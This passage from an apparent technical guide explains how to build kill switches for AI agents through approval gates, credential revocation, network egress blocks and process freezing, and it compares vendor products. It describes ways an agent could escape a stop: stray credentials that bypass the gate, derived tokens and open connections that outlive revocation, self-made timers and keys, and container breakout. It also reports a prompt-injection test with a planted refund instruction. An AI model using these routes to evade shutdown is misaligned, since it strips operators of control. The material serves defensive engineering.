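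If the wrapper cannot reach the gate, it refuses to act, so the design fails closed. When Khan killed the gate mid-session and restarted it, the gate still refused the duplicates and the stopped runs it had recorded on disk. The gate does not save effects that are still waiting for approval, so the wrapper has to submit those again. A held effect could also wait forever if no supervisor is on duty. Khan tested a timer that rejects such effects after a set period, and a late approval did not revive them.

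Even a gate this small can have serious bugs. During development, an agent could resubmit a held effect as one that needed no approval. The gate would release it, and then release it again when the supervisor approved the original request. A test program that tried random command sequences found this bug. A second check, which worked through every possible sequence in a small model of the gate, found a different one. A team that writes its own gate should expect similar mistakes and probably needs the same kinds of tests.

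In the live LangGraph runs, the gate reduced the leaks from 215 in 1,200 to none. Khan also planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, a trick known as *prompt injection*. GPT-4o followed it in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in seven and Gemini in none. Without the gate, all 121 refunds went through during the framework's approval pause. The gate stopped them all, but it holds a planted refund just as it would a real one, so the supervisor still has to tell them apart.

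The gate adds little delay. On 20 τ-bench episodes, it took a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write and at most 3.3. It refused none of the 20 legitimate writes. Saving each decision to disk before answering raises the typical delay to 7–11 milliseconds. In that mode, the gate handled about 12,000 admissions a second with 128 programs submitting in parallel, but only 124 a second with one. Either rate is far more than a refund desk needs. The measurements come from a single workstation, and a gate in another data centre would be slower.

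### Paths around the gate

All of this holds only for effects that reach the gate. *Causality Laundering* (2026), a paper on what agents can infer from a gate's refusals, lists three classic requirements for such a gate. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the gate. The others are that the agent cannot tamper with the gate, and that people can analyse and test its rules. The paper's gate is a *proxy*, a separate process that carries every message between the model's side and the server that runs the tools. With a proxy, developers don't have to wrap tools one by one, but it misses any tool that uses another connection.

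Forgetting to wrap a tool is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the tool still works perfectly and nobody has a reason to look. Khan provides a program that searches code for tools called without a wrapper. It cannot check other companies' software or follow calls that a program constructs as it runs. Models can also make up tool names. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 117 of 1,000 runs, and the invented names included "create_replenishment_order". If a harness passes unknown names to a general-purpose routine that tries to carry them out, that routine needs a wrapper too.

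A *shell*, the tool that lets an agent run typed commands, causes a different problem. The wrapper receives one request to run one command, but that command may start a script that sends a hundred emails, and approving the command lets them all through. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, works at a lower level by intercepting *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or a network connection. It can therefore block one harmful request made by a command and let the rest proceed.

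*AgentBouncer* uses a language model to evaluate requests that its preset rules do not cover, then reuses the answers for the rest of the run. This may suit everyday permissions, but it is a poor basis for a kill switch. A stop should not wait for a model's output, and a request the model allowed earlier should not still get through after someone has pressed the switch. In such a system, the stop should be a fixed rule that the system checks before consulting the model or its stored answers.

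An agent that finds a stray credential can bypass the firm's tools, including any wrapper, by contacting the provider directly. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reported that the token the PocketOS agent found worked across Railway's entire API, and that Crane said nothing had warned him of this. A firm can close this path by keeping working credentials where only the gate can use them and revoking any others it finds.

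The gate must also be at the right point on each path. If it checks the office-supplies agent's large orders when they enter the queue, it will have released all eleven by 9:10, and the stop at ten o'clock will not block any of them. The wrapper belongs on the queue program, so that the gate checks each order just before it goes to the supplier.

Even a developer who controls the whole system can miscount the paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents with a gate built into its core. The developer first claimed that all 123 paths from the agents to the system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after a recount found 59 paths, of which 43 were checked. A firm that connects an agent to a dozen outside services is unlikely to count better on its first attempt. Network rules that let the tools reach only the gate make these errors less dangerous, because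 a forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to contact an outside service.

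## Revoking the agent's credentials

An agent that gets around the gate still needs a credential that the service it calls will accept. Many products offer a single button for revoking credentials, but it often only stops the agent from getting new ones. Credentials the agent already holds may work for another hour.

### How an agent gets a token

Many services accept an *access token*, a string of characters that gives its holder certain permissions for a limited time. The firm's *identity provider*, the system that manages its accounts and logins, usually issues it. The office-supplies agent might get and use a token like this:

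1. At nine the timer starts the harness. The harness contacts the *authorization server*, the part of the identity provider that issues tokens, and proves with a private key that it belongs to the office-supplies agent.
2. The authorization server looks up the agent's record to confirm that the agent is active and may use the ordering service.
3. It sends back an access token valid for 60 minutes.
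4. The harness attaches the token to each order, and the ordering service checks the token before accepting the order.
5. Just before ten, the harness returns to the authorization server for a new token.

An agent that acts for a particular person also needs proof of that person's identity. Okta's developer reference *ai agents* shows such an agent exchanging a record of the user's sign-in for the access token.

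If an administrator disables the agent's account at 9:10, the authorization server will refuse the next renewal. But the ordering service doesn't contact the authorization server at step 4, so it will keep accepting the token issued at 9:00 until 10:00.

To create a *self-contained token*, the issuer writes the agent's identity, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it digitally. Any service can verify the signature with the issuer's public key. This check is fast and works even when the issuer is offline, but disabling the agent's account doesn't change the token, so a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires.

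Other tokens are random strings, so the service has to look each one up, in its own database or by asking the issuer. The lookup fails once someone has cancelled the token. API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use, generally work this way too. The service can cancel a key quickly, but many keys have no expiry date and stay valid until someone cancels them.

The firm often can't choose between the two kinds of token, because whoever runs the service decides how it checks them. The credentials line of the inventory should therefore record the kind of token, its lifetime and where to revoke it.

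### Okta's kill switch

Okta, an identity software company, includes what it calls a kill switch in its product for managing AI agents. To use it, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to the agent, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. This prevents the agent from obtaining new tokens, but existing tokens stay valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them.

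Deactivating an agent is only the first step, because it leaves the agent's credentials and linked applications unaffected, according to Okta's guide to agent statuses. Deleting the agent's record removes it only from Okta, so the agent still exists on the platform where it was built. An administrator can switch off an agent's public key only if the agent has at least two.

The third step may stop more than the responder intends. In October 2026 Okta added a way to put several tool servers behind one authorization server, according to Releasebot's *Okta for AI Agents Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Disabling a shared server would presumably cut off every agent that gets its tokens there. A firm that wants to be able to stop one agent alone should give it its own authorization server, or at least know which other agents share its server.

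In March 2026 Okta said it could "instantly revoke all access tokens" when an agent misbehaved, and called this a kill switch. Its undated support article describes the slower manual procedure. In September Okta was still presenting a kill switch that revokes active tokens and ends sessions as a planned feature, according to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*.

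That feature does not appear in Okta's (2026) release notes for its 12 November version. Releasebot had not listed it by 19 November either, although it listed session revocation in a separate version for agents that serve a firm's customers. Okta may have released the feature without listing it, but until a customer has tested it, it is safer to assume that old tokens remain valid.

GDP Labs' agent gateway has the same limitation as Okta's. Its documentation, *Agent Lifecycle*, describes revoking an agent as a "permanent kill switch", yet the agent's existing tokens still work until they expire.

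With any such product, the responder should block new tokens before revoking the existing ones. Otherwise, the harness could renew its token between the two steps. The written procedure should list every step, because a responder who has to find three settings pages under pressure will probably miss one.

### What a shorter lifetime buys

If a responder only blocks new tokens, an agent with a 60-minute token keeps its access for up to 60 minutes, or 30 on average if the stop comes at a random point in the token's life. At one wrong €200 order a minute, the firm could lose up to €12,000, or €6,000 on average. A five-minute token lowers the maximum to five minutes and €1,000, but that is the entire loss the firm accepted in the previous calculation, so no time is left for detection.

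The average applies to a single token. An agent with several tokens keeps some access until the last one expires. If it holds *n* tokens, each with lifetime *L*, and obtained them at unrelated times, then:

expected time until the last token expires = *L* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

This comes to 48 minutes for four 60-minute tokens and almost 55 for ten, so a team should plan for the full lifetime.

Shorter token lifetimes mean more renewals. A thousand agents with one five-minute token each need about 3.3 renewals a second, compared with 0.28 for 60-minute tokens. With four five-minute tokens each, they need about 13 a second. That is a modest load for a large identity provider, though the firm should check whether its contract limits the number of requests.

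A bigger drawback of short-lived tokens is that an outage cuts off more agents. If the authorization server fails for ten minutes and agents renew only at expiry, about a sixth of those on 60-minute tokens will lose access, compared with all of those on five-minute tokens. Some services also accept a token for a few minutes after it expires, in case two computers' clocks disagree. This hardly matters for a 60-minute token but could double the life of a five-minute one.

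In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". But expiry prevents this only if an independent person or system must approve each renewal, because a harness that renews its own token every five minutes can run for years.

### Checking each use, or announcing the change

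A service can close the gap by checking the token with the issuer at every request, which is called *introspection*, so that revocation takes effect at the agent's next request. If 1,000 agents each make one request a second, the issuer has to handle 1,000 checks a second, about 300 times the traffic of five-minute renewals. Caching each result for 30 seconds reduces this load, but a revoked token may then work for up to 30 more seconds. The service also needs a rule for when it can't reach the issuer. If it rejects all requests in that case, which is called failing closed, an outage at the issuer stops every agent at once.

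OAuth, the standard that many services use to grant programs limited access, also defines a revocation request. A program often receives an access token and a longer-lived *refresh token*, which it uses only to obtain new access tokens. Revoking the refresh token stops the program from obtaining more, but the access token it already has may keep working if the service verifies it without a lookup.

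A command that revokes access across a whole organisation can still leave many credentials working. Buildkite, a service that builds and tests software, lets administrators cancel all OAuth access to their organisation during a suspected security incident. According to Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, the command runs in the background, so it may still be running after the administrator clicks the button. It does not affect personal API tokens, browser sessions, OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token, or the tokens of Buildkite's own build machines. The command cancels the administrator's own OAuth access, including command-line access, so a responder who needs that access for the next step should have another means of access.

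The identity provider can also notify services of changes, such as the end of a session, using messages defined in the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, a standard from the OpenID Foundation. A service that receives such a message can reject a self-contained token before it expires, without checking with the provider on every request. But both sides have to support the standard, and if a message gets lost, the token works until it expires. Firms should therefore also keep token lifetimes short.

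Okta says its Universal Logout can end compromised sessions across applications in seconds. Each application has to add support for it, and Okta's November release notes mention one that had just done so. A firm needs to check whether each application its agent uses supports Universal Logout.

A token theft in 2025 shows what can happen without a shared channel. Hundreds of companies used Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, to talk to potential customers, and gave it tokens for their Salesforce accounts. Attackers stole those tokens and used them between 8 and 17 August to copy data from more than 700 organisations, according to Okta. Drift's credentials were revoked on 20 August, but Cloudflare, an affected company, didn't hear about the problem until 23 August.

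Okta, which sells products to solve this problem, blames the lack of a common way to announce revocations. Its own dates suggest that slow detection mattered more. Twelve days passed between the first theft and the revocation, and most or all of the copying had happened by then. With a faster announcement, Cloudflare would have known sooner what it had to investigate, but nobody could have announced the revocation before someone noticed the theft.

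### A broker that keeps the secret

A *credential broker* holds the secret so that the agent never receives it. The harness identifies itself to the broker and requests an action, and the broker attaches the secret and forwards the request. To stop the agent, a responder sets the broker to refuse the agent's requests. The secret stays the same, so other agents that rely on it can keep working.

The gate is a natural place for the broker. In the refund example, the wrapper sends the money, so the payment credential is in the harness, where the agent might find it. If the gate held the credential and sent the money instead, there would be no payment credential in the harness for the agent to take.

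Okta (2026) announced a broker called Agent Gateway in July. According to Okta, it withholds the credentials for a firm's tools from the agent, checks the identity of the agent and its user at each call, and can block a rogue agent without changing any keys. The agent must support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Okta says deactivation blocks new connections, so a buyer should ask whether it also closes those already open.

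Some brokers give the agent a short-lived credential instead of making the call themselves. The agent then holds a token, so the delay returns. OpenAI warns that a broker can prevent new credentials from being issued while session and access tokens remain valid, and that responders have to account for these tokens separately.

Agents that run on a timer need particular attention because no user is signed in when they start, which tempts developers to put a permanent key in their code. Okta's *New AI release highlights* (2026) lists an early-access product from July that lets such agents get credentials on demand.

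A broker holds many secrets in one place, which makes it an attractive target, and if it fails, every agent that relies on it stops. It also protects only the secrets that the firm has moved into it, so it would not have blocked the over-broad token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file.

### Credentials that survive the stop

People hesitate to revoke a shared key. If the office-supplies agent uses the same key as the warehouse software, revoking that key also stops deliveries, and somebody may spend ten minutes deciding whether that is acceptable. OpenAI advises against giving agents shared or long-lived keys. Sherlock also recommends giving an agent a separate identity from the person who launched it. Otherwise, stopping the agent may lock an employee out, and the logs won't show whether the agent or the employee took an action. Firms can't always follow this advice. Okta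 says that IT teams often give purchased agents fixed credentials because they can't easily modify the agents' code.

Stray keys turn up in data as well as in configuration files. The data exposed at Cloudflare in the Drift theft included 104 API tokens, and cancelling Drift's access would not have disabled any of them. An agent that reads support tickets could collect keys in the same way, so responders should check what the agent has read and revoke any keys they find there. Scanning that data for keys beforehand leaves less to do during an emergency.

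A sub-agent may hold a copy of its parent's token or a new token derived from it. Revoking the original also disables any copies, so one revocation is enough for the cartridge agent. A derived token has its own expiry time and may survive the revocation. If each agent can exchange its token for a new 60-minute one, a sub-agent that does so in the 59th minute has access until almost two hours after the first token was issued, and its own sub-agent could extend this to almost three. If the responder has disabled only the parent, these exchanges may continue after the stop. The authorization server should never give a derived token a later expiry than its parent's, and it should refuse to exchange tokens that trace back to a stopped agent.

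To do this, the server needs a record of who delegated to whom. Okta says its Agent-to-Agent Connections product writes this delegation chain into each token and limits each agent to the data and systems its task requires. The chain is harder to maintain between companies. Okta warns that restrictions such as "read-only" are rarely preserved when a token crosses into another organisation's system, and calls revocation across organisations an unsolved problem for the industry. If a sub-agent runs at another vendor, the firm should know in advance how to cancel the sub-agent's access at the service it uses, without waiting for that vendor.

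An agent that can create credentials can keep its access after a revocation. It may have made a new API key before the stop, for an ordinary reason, and that key won't be in the inventory. Buildkite's command does not affect authorisations made after the administrator confirms it, and it leaves browser sessions open. An agent that controls a signed-in browser could approve a new connection and regain access. Agents should not have permission to create keys, register other agents or change their own access. If an agent does have such permission, the responder must also list and revoke every credential created since the first harmful action.

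### Replaying the old token

A confirmation in the identity provider's console shows that the provider has recorded the change. To find out whether a service will still accept the old token, the team has to try it:

1. Obtain a fresh token for a test agent and keep a copy in a secure place outside the agent's environment.
2. Use the copy for a harmless request at each service, such as reading a test record. Every service should accept it.
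3. Trigger the revocation and note the time.
4. Repeat the request at each service every second until it fails, and for several minutes afterwards.
5. Try to obtain a new token with the old refresh token and with the agent's private key.
6. Do the same with the tokens of every sub-agent.

The requests should come from a machine that the gate and the network block do not cover. Otherwise the block may cause the refusal while the token still works. The token has to be fresh because one with two minutes left would soon expire anyway, and the team might mistake that for a successful revocation. A second, unrevoked token should keep working throughout, to rule out an outage at the service.

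One refused request does not show that a service has cut the agent off. A large service may run on many servers, and some may still accept the credential, based on an old answer in memory, after others have started to refuse it. The propagation time for a service is the time from the trigger to the last accepted request, and the agent's propagation time is that of its slowest service. A firm that uses Microsoft Entra or a large cloud platform should use the documented delay for each kind of change, such as disabling an agent or deleting a key, as an estimate until it has measured its own.

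If the ordering service refuses the token four seconds after the stop but the email service accepts it for the full hour, the agent can keep sending messages during that hour. The firm then has to shorten the life of the email token, put a broker in front of the email account, or block the agent's connection to it.

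## Stopping the process and cutting its network

An agent can't use a working token if it can't reach the service or is no longer running. To contain a running agent, a responder blocks new starts, cuts the network, and then freezes or kills the process. A script can send all three commands within a second, but a person working by hand should keep to that order. If the responder kills the process first, other software may start a new copy before the network block is in place. If the agent is destroying local files, however, the responder should freeze it immediately, because the first two steps don't protect those files.

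### Keeping the agent from starting again

Servers often restart programs that stop. The office-supplies harness might run under a *service manager*, a program that starts other programs and replaces them when they crash. If the responder kills the harness directly at 9:10, the service manager may treat this as a crash and start a new copy within seconds, so the responder has to stop the harness through the service manager. The responder must also disable the timer, which would otherwise start the agent again at nine the next morning, and any other trigger that can launch it, such as an incoming email or a parent agent.

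Many firms run their agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing *containers*, which isolate programs from one another on a shared machine. Kubernetes groups containers into *pods*. Suspending a scheduled job prevents later runs but doesn't stop the current one. If an operator kills the process inside a container, Kubernetes restarts the container by default. Deleting the whole pod doesn't help either if the firm has set Kubernetes to keep a certain number of copies running, because Kubernetes will create a replacement.

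A team can block new pods from all these sources by giving the agent its own *namespace*, a separate section of the system, and setting that namespace's pod quota to zero. Kubernetes then refuses to create new pods but leaves existing ones running, so the responder can still examine them. Containers can restart inside an existing pod, so the responder must eventually delete the pod.

An agent that can run commands may also have created its own timer, perhaps for a good reason, and nobody will have listed it. A rule that blocks the harness from running, whatever launches it, covers this case too.

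### One way out of the network

A responder can't list every address an agent might contact, so the block should be in place before anything goes wrong. Under *deny-by-default egress*, the firewall refuses all outgoing traffic except to destinations the firm has allowed. The simplest version allows only one destination, a proxy that forwards approved requests. To cut off an agent, the responder sets the proxy to refuse its requests. If the proxy can't distinguish between agents, the responder will have to cut them all off together.

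CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes how the security company contains the agents it uses to practise attacks. Its network allows outgoing traffic only to necessary destinations, such as the model provider, and routes it through proxies that inspect and log it. Another proxy, close to the agent, checks each connection against a list of allowed domains. It also blocks the metadata service, where a program on a rented server can often get credentials. The proxy looks up each domain name once and connects only to the address it found, so nobody can point an approved name at a forbidden address between the check and the connection.

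CrowdStrike says that none of these agents have escaped, but it is reporting on its own tests, and some of the protective layers may be inactive in a given experiment.

In Kubernetes, network policies control which connections a pod may make. The Kubernetes documentation page *Network Policies* includes a ready-made policy that blocks all outgoing traffic from a namespace. A team can add a second policy that allows traffic to the proxy.

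Writing such a policy during an emergency is risky because Kubernetes allows any connection that at least one policy allows. If an existing policy lets the agent reach supplier B, a new deny-all policy won't block that connection, so the responder has to delete the existing policy. A policy also has no effect unless the *network plugin*, the component that handles traffic between pods, enforces it. Even then, the change takes time to spread, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, the API can't show when this has finished.

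Some traffic gets past a working policy. A pod can always communicate with the machine it runs on, and most plugins don't apply the policy to pods that share that machine's network address. A deny-all policy also blocks *DNS*, the service that looks up the address for a domain name, so teams often add an exception for it. An agent could then send data out in the names it looks up. If the proxy does the lookups, the agent doesn't need the exception.

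### Connections that survive a new rule

A new firewall rule may block new connections but leave the agent's open ones working. Many firewalls check a connection only when it starts and apply that decision to the rest of its packets, which is faster than checking each one. The Kubernetes plugin Kindnet works this way, according to its *Network Policies* documentation.

Programs commonly reuse connections, so a new firewall rule can miss later requests as well as those already under way. Suppose the office-supplies harness opens a connection to supplier B for the 9:02 order and keeps it open to save time later. At 9:10 a responder adds a rule that blocks supplier B. The firewall still lets through the 9:11 retry and every later order, because they use the old connection.

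A new policy may or may not close existing connections, depending on the plugin. Kubernetes calls this behavior "implementation defined", so a team has to test its own plugin.

The large cloud providers are more definite, but the behavior they describe is mostly unhelpful for a kill switch. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, security groups, the firewalls around Amazon's virtual machines, keep allowing traffic on the connections they track after a rule change until those connections time out. The default timeout is 432,000 seconds, or five days, on most types of machine and 350 seconds on most of the Nitro v6 generation. The timeout counts only idle time, so an agent that places an order every minute over the same tracked connection could keep ordering indefinitely.

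A connection is more likely to stay open after a firm removes the rule that allowed it if the firm's rules are narrow, because narrow rules make AWS track the connection. If the rules allow all traffic in both directions, AWS generally doesn't track the connection, and removing the rule cuts it immediately. AWS also tracks connections through a NAT gateway, a common route from a private network to the internet, whatever the rules are.

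Microsoft says that existing connections in its Azure cloud also continue after a customer removes the rule that allowed them. A Microsoft employee in the forum thread *NSG Rule time to be effective* says the same happens when a customer changes a rule to block traffic, and suggests allowing 30 seconds for the change to take effect. According to Huawei Cloud's *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*, changes to inbound rules affect existing connections at once, but changes to outbound rules, which a kill switch needs, affect only new ones.

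A firewall can drop existing connections when the rule that allowed them is removed. The developers of OpenStack, software for running private clouds, treated surviving connections as a bug and fixed it in one of their firewalls in 2016. That firewall now marks a remembered connection as invalid once no rule allows it, according to OpenStack's *Existing connections are not dropped with ovs-firewall when rule is removed*.

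A responder can close open connections in several ways:

- **Use a filter that has no memory.** AWS recommends a network ACL, which checks all traffic against its rules regardless of earlier decisions. A block in either direction breaks existing connections. The ACL covers a whole *subnet*, a section of the firm's network, so agents should have a subnet of their own.
- **Make the firewall forget.** On a Linux firewall that the firm runs itself, the responder first adds the block and then deletes the remembered entries for the agent's address. The firewall checks the next packet as if it were new.
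- **Close the connections at the proxy.** If the proxy approved an encrypted tunnel when the agent opened it, removing the site from the allowed list may not affect that tunnel. The proxy has to end the tunnel as well as refuse new ones.
- **Kill the process.** The operating system then closes the process's connections, although a request that has already left may still take effect.

AWS security groups don't affect lookups through Amazon's own DNS service, so DNS requires a separate block. AWS sells a DNS firewall for this purpose.

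To test the cut, the team should open a connection before the block and send a harmless request over it every second. A test that opens a new connection after the block would pass even if existing connections still worked.

### Freezing, killing and asking politely

The least forceful way to stop a process is a *termination signal*, the usual request for a normal shutdown, which a program can ignore. When someone deletes a pod, Kubernetes sends this signal and by default waits up to 30 seconds before killing any process still running. The agent that deleted 48,000 files, at 466 a second, could have deleted about 14,000 in that time. The wait is much safer if the agent has already lost its network access and can't reach any valuable files.

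The responder can shorten the wait to one second. Kubernetes can also force the deletion with no wait, but it then removes the pod from its records before the machine confirms that the process has ended, so the agent may still be running.

Freezing works without the agent's cooperation because the operating system stops giving its processes time on the processor. The processes stay in memory, which may hold information missing from the logs, such as the request the agent was about to send, the keys it collected and the sub-agents it started. A responder could use all of this to work out which credentials to revoke. Any copy of the memory will contain live secrets, so the firm has to store it as carefully as the secrets themselves.

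A frozen agent resumes where it left off if somebody unfreezes it, possibly with its connections still open. While frozen, it can hold up other programs, for example by keeping a database record locked. It also stops answering health checks. If the team has set these up, Kubernetes will, on default settings, restart the container after about half a minute, which destroys the evidence and starts the agent again. The team has to arrange freezing in advance because Kubernetes has no command for freezing a pod, so someone with access to the machine must use the underlying container software.

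Killing a process is more reliable than pausing it, because a killed process can't be resumed. A process can't block a kill signal, though one that is waiting for a disk may take a while to exit. The responder should kill the whole container and not just the harness, since a script that the agent started can keep running after the harness stops. Killing the container erases everything in its memory, including any records the harness hasn't saved.

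For most business agents, a sensible default is to freeze the agent, copy its memory and then kill it. A timer should kill it after perhaps ten minutes even if nobody has copied the memory. If a gate outside the agent already logs every request, the copy is less useful, and the responder may as well kill the agent immediately.

### Where the agent runs

| Where it runs | Blocking new starts | Cutting the network | Freezing or killing |
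|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Set the pod quota to zero; disable timers | Close the proxy to the agent; delete the policies that allow traffic | Freeze through the container software; delete the pod |
| Virtual machine | Disable timers and any service that replaces stopped machines | Disconnect the virtual network card, or block the subnet | Pause and copy the memory from outside; power off |
| Employee laptop | Block the agent program with security software on the laptop | Isolate the laptop with the same software | Kill the agent and everything it started |
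| Vendor's hosted platform | Turn off the firm's own triggers; the vendor must block the rest | Refuse the platform's connections to the firm's systems; the vendor must block the rest | Only the vendor can do this, or the customer through the vendor's controls |

Containers on the same machine share the core of its operating system, and freezing a container may not affect an agent that has broken out of it. A *virtual machine* has its own operating system, and the software that runs it from outside can pause it, copy its memory or disconnect it even if the agent has taken over everything inside. CrowdStrike gives each harness its own disposable virtual machine so that staff can inspect the machine and return it to an earlier state.

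A firm that rents virtual machines usually doesn't control that outer software. The cloud provider's normal stop command typically signals the operating system to shut down first, which may take minutes. An ordinary disk snapshot doesn't include the memory, so the firm should find out what its provider offers before relying on memory as evidence.

Laptops are harder to contain. The agent often runs under the employee's own login, with access to the employee's files and browser sessions. The office firewall doesn't cover the laptop when the employee works at home. If the laptop is offline, the stop command can't reach it until it reconnects, and meanwhile the agent can keep deleting local files. Closing the lid usually just puts the laptop to sleep, and the agent resumes when someone opens it again.

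Software on the laptop therefore has to enforce the stop. SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents* (2026) describes a product that lists approved and unapproved agents on Windows and macOS computers. According to SiliconANGLE, administrators can name the agents that may run on a managed computer, and the product blocks all others.

If the office-supplies firm rented its agent on a vendor's platform, it could revoke the access it had granted, refuse connections from the platform, freeze the company card and turn off any of its own schedules or email rules that start the agent. It could do all this without calling the vendor. But if the agent places orders through an account in the vendor's name, or sends email from the vendor's servers, only the vendor can block those orders and emails. The vendor also has to end the running session, stop any sub-agents and clear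 queued work, unless it gives customers a button for this.

If the vendor provides a stop button, the customer should test whether it ends running sessions or only prevents new ones. The contract should name an emergency contact who answers at any hour and set a maximum time for a stop. It should also require the vendor to keep the logs and, if possible, a copy of the agent's memory. If the customer blocks connections from the platform, it may cut off every agent it has there, unless each one has its own identity.

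### What CrowdStrike and NVIDIA offer

CrowdStrike launched a product called AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026, The Indian Express reported. It is available to customers of Falcon Guardian, the company's software for monitoring agents. CrowdStrike says an authorised administrator can use it to stop a running agent, prevent the agent from restarting on one or more chosen computers, and cut its access to the corporate network.

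The announcement promises to terminate an agent "where it runs", but the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", meaning the laptop or server itself. The gateway sits in front of a firm's AI traffic, including calls to tools. Stopping an agent there would presumably leave its process running with access to local files, and would miss any traffic that takes another route. SiliconANGLE reported in September that the gateway was in pre-beta, with general release due the following quarter, so a buyer has reason to ask which parts work today.

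The block on restarting applies only to the computers the administrator selects, so a copy of the agent on another computer could presumably still start. A buyer may also want to ask whether cutting "enterprise network access" stops an agent on a home connection from reaching the public internet. CrowdStrike's announcement gives no stopping times or test results, so a firm would have to run its own tests. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, says the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

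NVIDIA's OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox. According to *OpenShell*, a supervisor outside the agent's process checks every outgoing request. For some types of traffic, the supervisor can let the agent read from a service while blocking changes through the same endpoint. It also acts as a credential broker.

A separate OpenShell component manages many sandboxes and their policies, so it would be a natural place to stop a whole class of agents. NVIDIA doesn't say how long a policy change takes to reach a running sandbox or what happens to open connections. A team can test both, because the software is free and, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, runs on x86 and Arm, the two main processor families.

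Sentry, the other product, runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit separate from the server's main processor, so an agent that took over the server's operating system should be unable to switch Sentry off. In NVIDIA's reference design, BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent and its model. Sentry also inspects the agent's external traffic and the memory of the environment the agent runs in. NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry can contain threats in milliseconds. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry can quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary.

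At the launch in September, HotHardware noted that NVIDIA had given few details about what it meant by containment in milliseconds. That speed would matter most for an agent deleting hundreds of files a second, but only if Sentry recognised the deletion as harmful and stopped the process as well as its traffic. HotHardware also reported that Sentry was available only on NVIDIA's own servers, so it wouldn't help with an agent on an employee's laptop.

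## Building the switch and protecting it from change

A usable kill switch cuts the agent off at the gate, the credentials, the network and the process with one command. At 9:10 nobody at the office-supplies firm has time to open four consoles, each of which may need a separate login. Okta's switch alone requires a responder to disable three components by hand.

### One command, four branches

The command first writes a *stop record*, a short entry in a database that no agent can write to. It names the agent or group to stop, the person who ordered the stop and the time. The switch then sends the order to four places at once: the gate, the credential issuer, the egress proxy and the *runtime*, the software that starts and runs the agent's processes. Each cuts the agent off independently and reports back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*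 (2026) has a similar design, in which one component makes the decision, existing controls for network, identity, endpoints and data carry it out, and a single record links the decision to what each control did.

The record comes first because a command reaches only the programs that are running when it goes out. A gate that crashed at 9:09 must be able to look up the stop when it restarts, and so must the timer that launches the agent the next morning. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a design in which each grant of authority has a number and a stop permanently retires that number, so a restart cannot revive the grant. The paper's tests, which used no real outside services, also show that the record needs a block at the point of effect. An already scheduled effect went through in a run with only the record and in two runs with only a cancellation.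 With the block in place, the effect failed every time, even after a restart.

The branches don't wait for each other, but each keeps its own internal order. The credential issuer refuses renewals before it revokes tokens, and the runtime blocks new starts before it freezes anything. A team might measure times like these:

| Branch | What it does | Confirms after |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Refuses all the agent's effects, including those on hold | 0.2 seconds |
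| Egress proxy | Refuses new requests and closes open tunnels | 1 second |
| Runtime | Blocks new starts, then freezes the processes | 2 seconds |
| Credential issuer | Blocks renewals, then revokes tokens until every service refuses them | 4 seconds |

The four cuts would take 7.2 seconds in sequence but take four seconds in parallel, the time of the slowest branch. A faster gate wouldn't change that. In sequence, a branch that hangs would also hold up every cut after it.

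If the email service accepts the old token for another hour, the stop takes an hour to complete, but the unwanted email may end sooner. Each path to an effect closes when the fastest cut that covers it takes hold, and new effects can start until the slowest path closes. Email from the harness server goes through the proxy, so it ends after one second. The cartridge sub-agent runs at another vendor, beyond the proxy and the runtime. If it has a copy of the email token, only revocation covers that path, so it can keep sending for the full hour. A team that wants a faster stop should start with paths like that one.

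### What counts as a confirmation

A branch should confirm that it has enforced the stop, but many systems confirm only that they have received the message. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested the difference on a system with eight gates and two relay programs, each of which passed revocations on to four gates. They cut the connection between the second relay and its gates and left everything else running. The relay accepted each revocation and saved it to disk, so the revocation looked successful to the sender. But the four gates behind the relay never received the revocations, and they let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. Each of the 112 wrote a file or a database row.

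The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again on a second set of machines. Once the connection was back, the gates refused all 225 calls. The share was about half because the test cut off half the gates, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

Liu and colleagues also tested it with a live agent running on GPT-4.1-mini. When the revocation reached the gates, they blocked all 31 calls the agent made afterward. When the revocation got stuck at the relay, the agent made 344 more calls and changed files or data 145 times.

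Confirmations from the gates themselves are better but can still mislead. The same paper checks three rules against eight cases, only one of which was a complete stop. The rule that trusted the relay wrongly accepted all seven incomplete stops as complete. The rule that trusted the gates' confirmations wrongly accepted five, mainly because an effect had still occurred or nobody had finished checking. Only the third rule, which also checked the receiving systems for effects until a fixed window had closed, got all eight right. Both that rule and the cases were devised for the paper, so the result illustrates the problem more than it tests the rule.

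The switch therefore needs three possible answers: stopped, still active and unknown. In Zhu and Wang's design, missing evidence always counts as unknown, even after a timeout, so a vendor's platform that reports nothing stays unknown indefinitely. Queues need particular care because two accurate reports can miss a message in transit. A queue may report that it is empty just before another program sends it a message, and the sender may report that it is empty just after. The office-supplies firm could catch this by comparing the order numbers the agent queued with those the queue program received.

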